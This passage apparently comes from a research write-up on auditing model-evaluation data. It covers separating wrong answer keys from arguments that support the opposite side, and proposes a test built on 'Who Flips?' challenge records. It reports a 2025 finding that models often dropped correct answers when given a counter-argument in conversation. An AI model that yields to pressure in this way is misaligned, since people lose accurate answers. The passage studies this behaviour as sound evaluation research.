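The second and fourth rows have the same answers throughout, but they can be distinguished by the assigned position. In the opposite-side item, the text supports an option other than the assigned one. In the answer-key error, the text supports the assigned option, and the strong models had already disagreed with the key. A misconception shared by many models would produce the same pattern as a wrong key, so a person should check the key against a reliable source.

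The builder may not need item response theory for the question about sides, because most models should find it easy and a confidence-weighted vote, like the one Nahum and colleagues used, would usually be enough. Items on which every model disagrees with the intended label need particular attention, since a curve can't be fitted to answers that don't vary. In the 2026 audit, the researchers set aside 27 items on which every generative model had rejected the recorded answer. After reading them, they judged 22 to be mislabelled and five to be subjective.

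None of the studies discussed here tests this combination on arguments written for assigned positions. The closest evidence is a 2025 study by Kim and Khashabi, as described by Nikeghbal and colleagues. It found that models often changed their answers in response to a counter-argument in conversation, even when they could pick the correct response with both side by side. This suggests that a model's final answer can change when challenged even though it can still judge the arguments, but picking the correct response is a different task from identifying the side a text takes.

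The challenge records from "Who Flips?" would suit a direct test of this method. Researchers could select the arguments that most often flipped the more stable models, add a random sample of the others, and ask a large panel of models which side each argument supports. Blind human readers would check the same texts. If the method works, the panel and the readers should agree that most of the effective arguments support their assigned side. The panel should also identify the arguments that support the opposite side among those that flipped no model.
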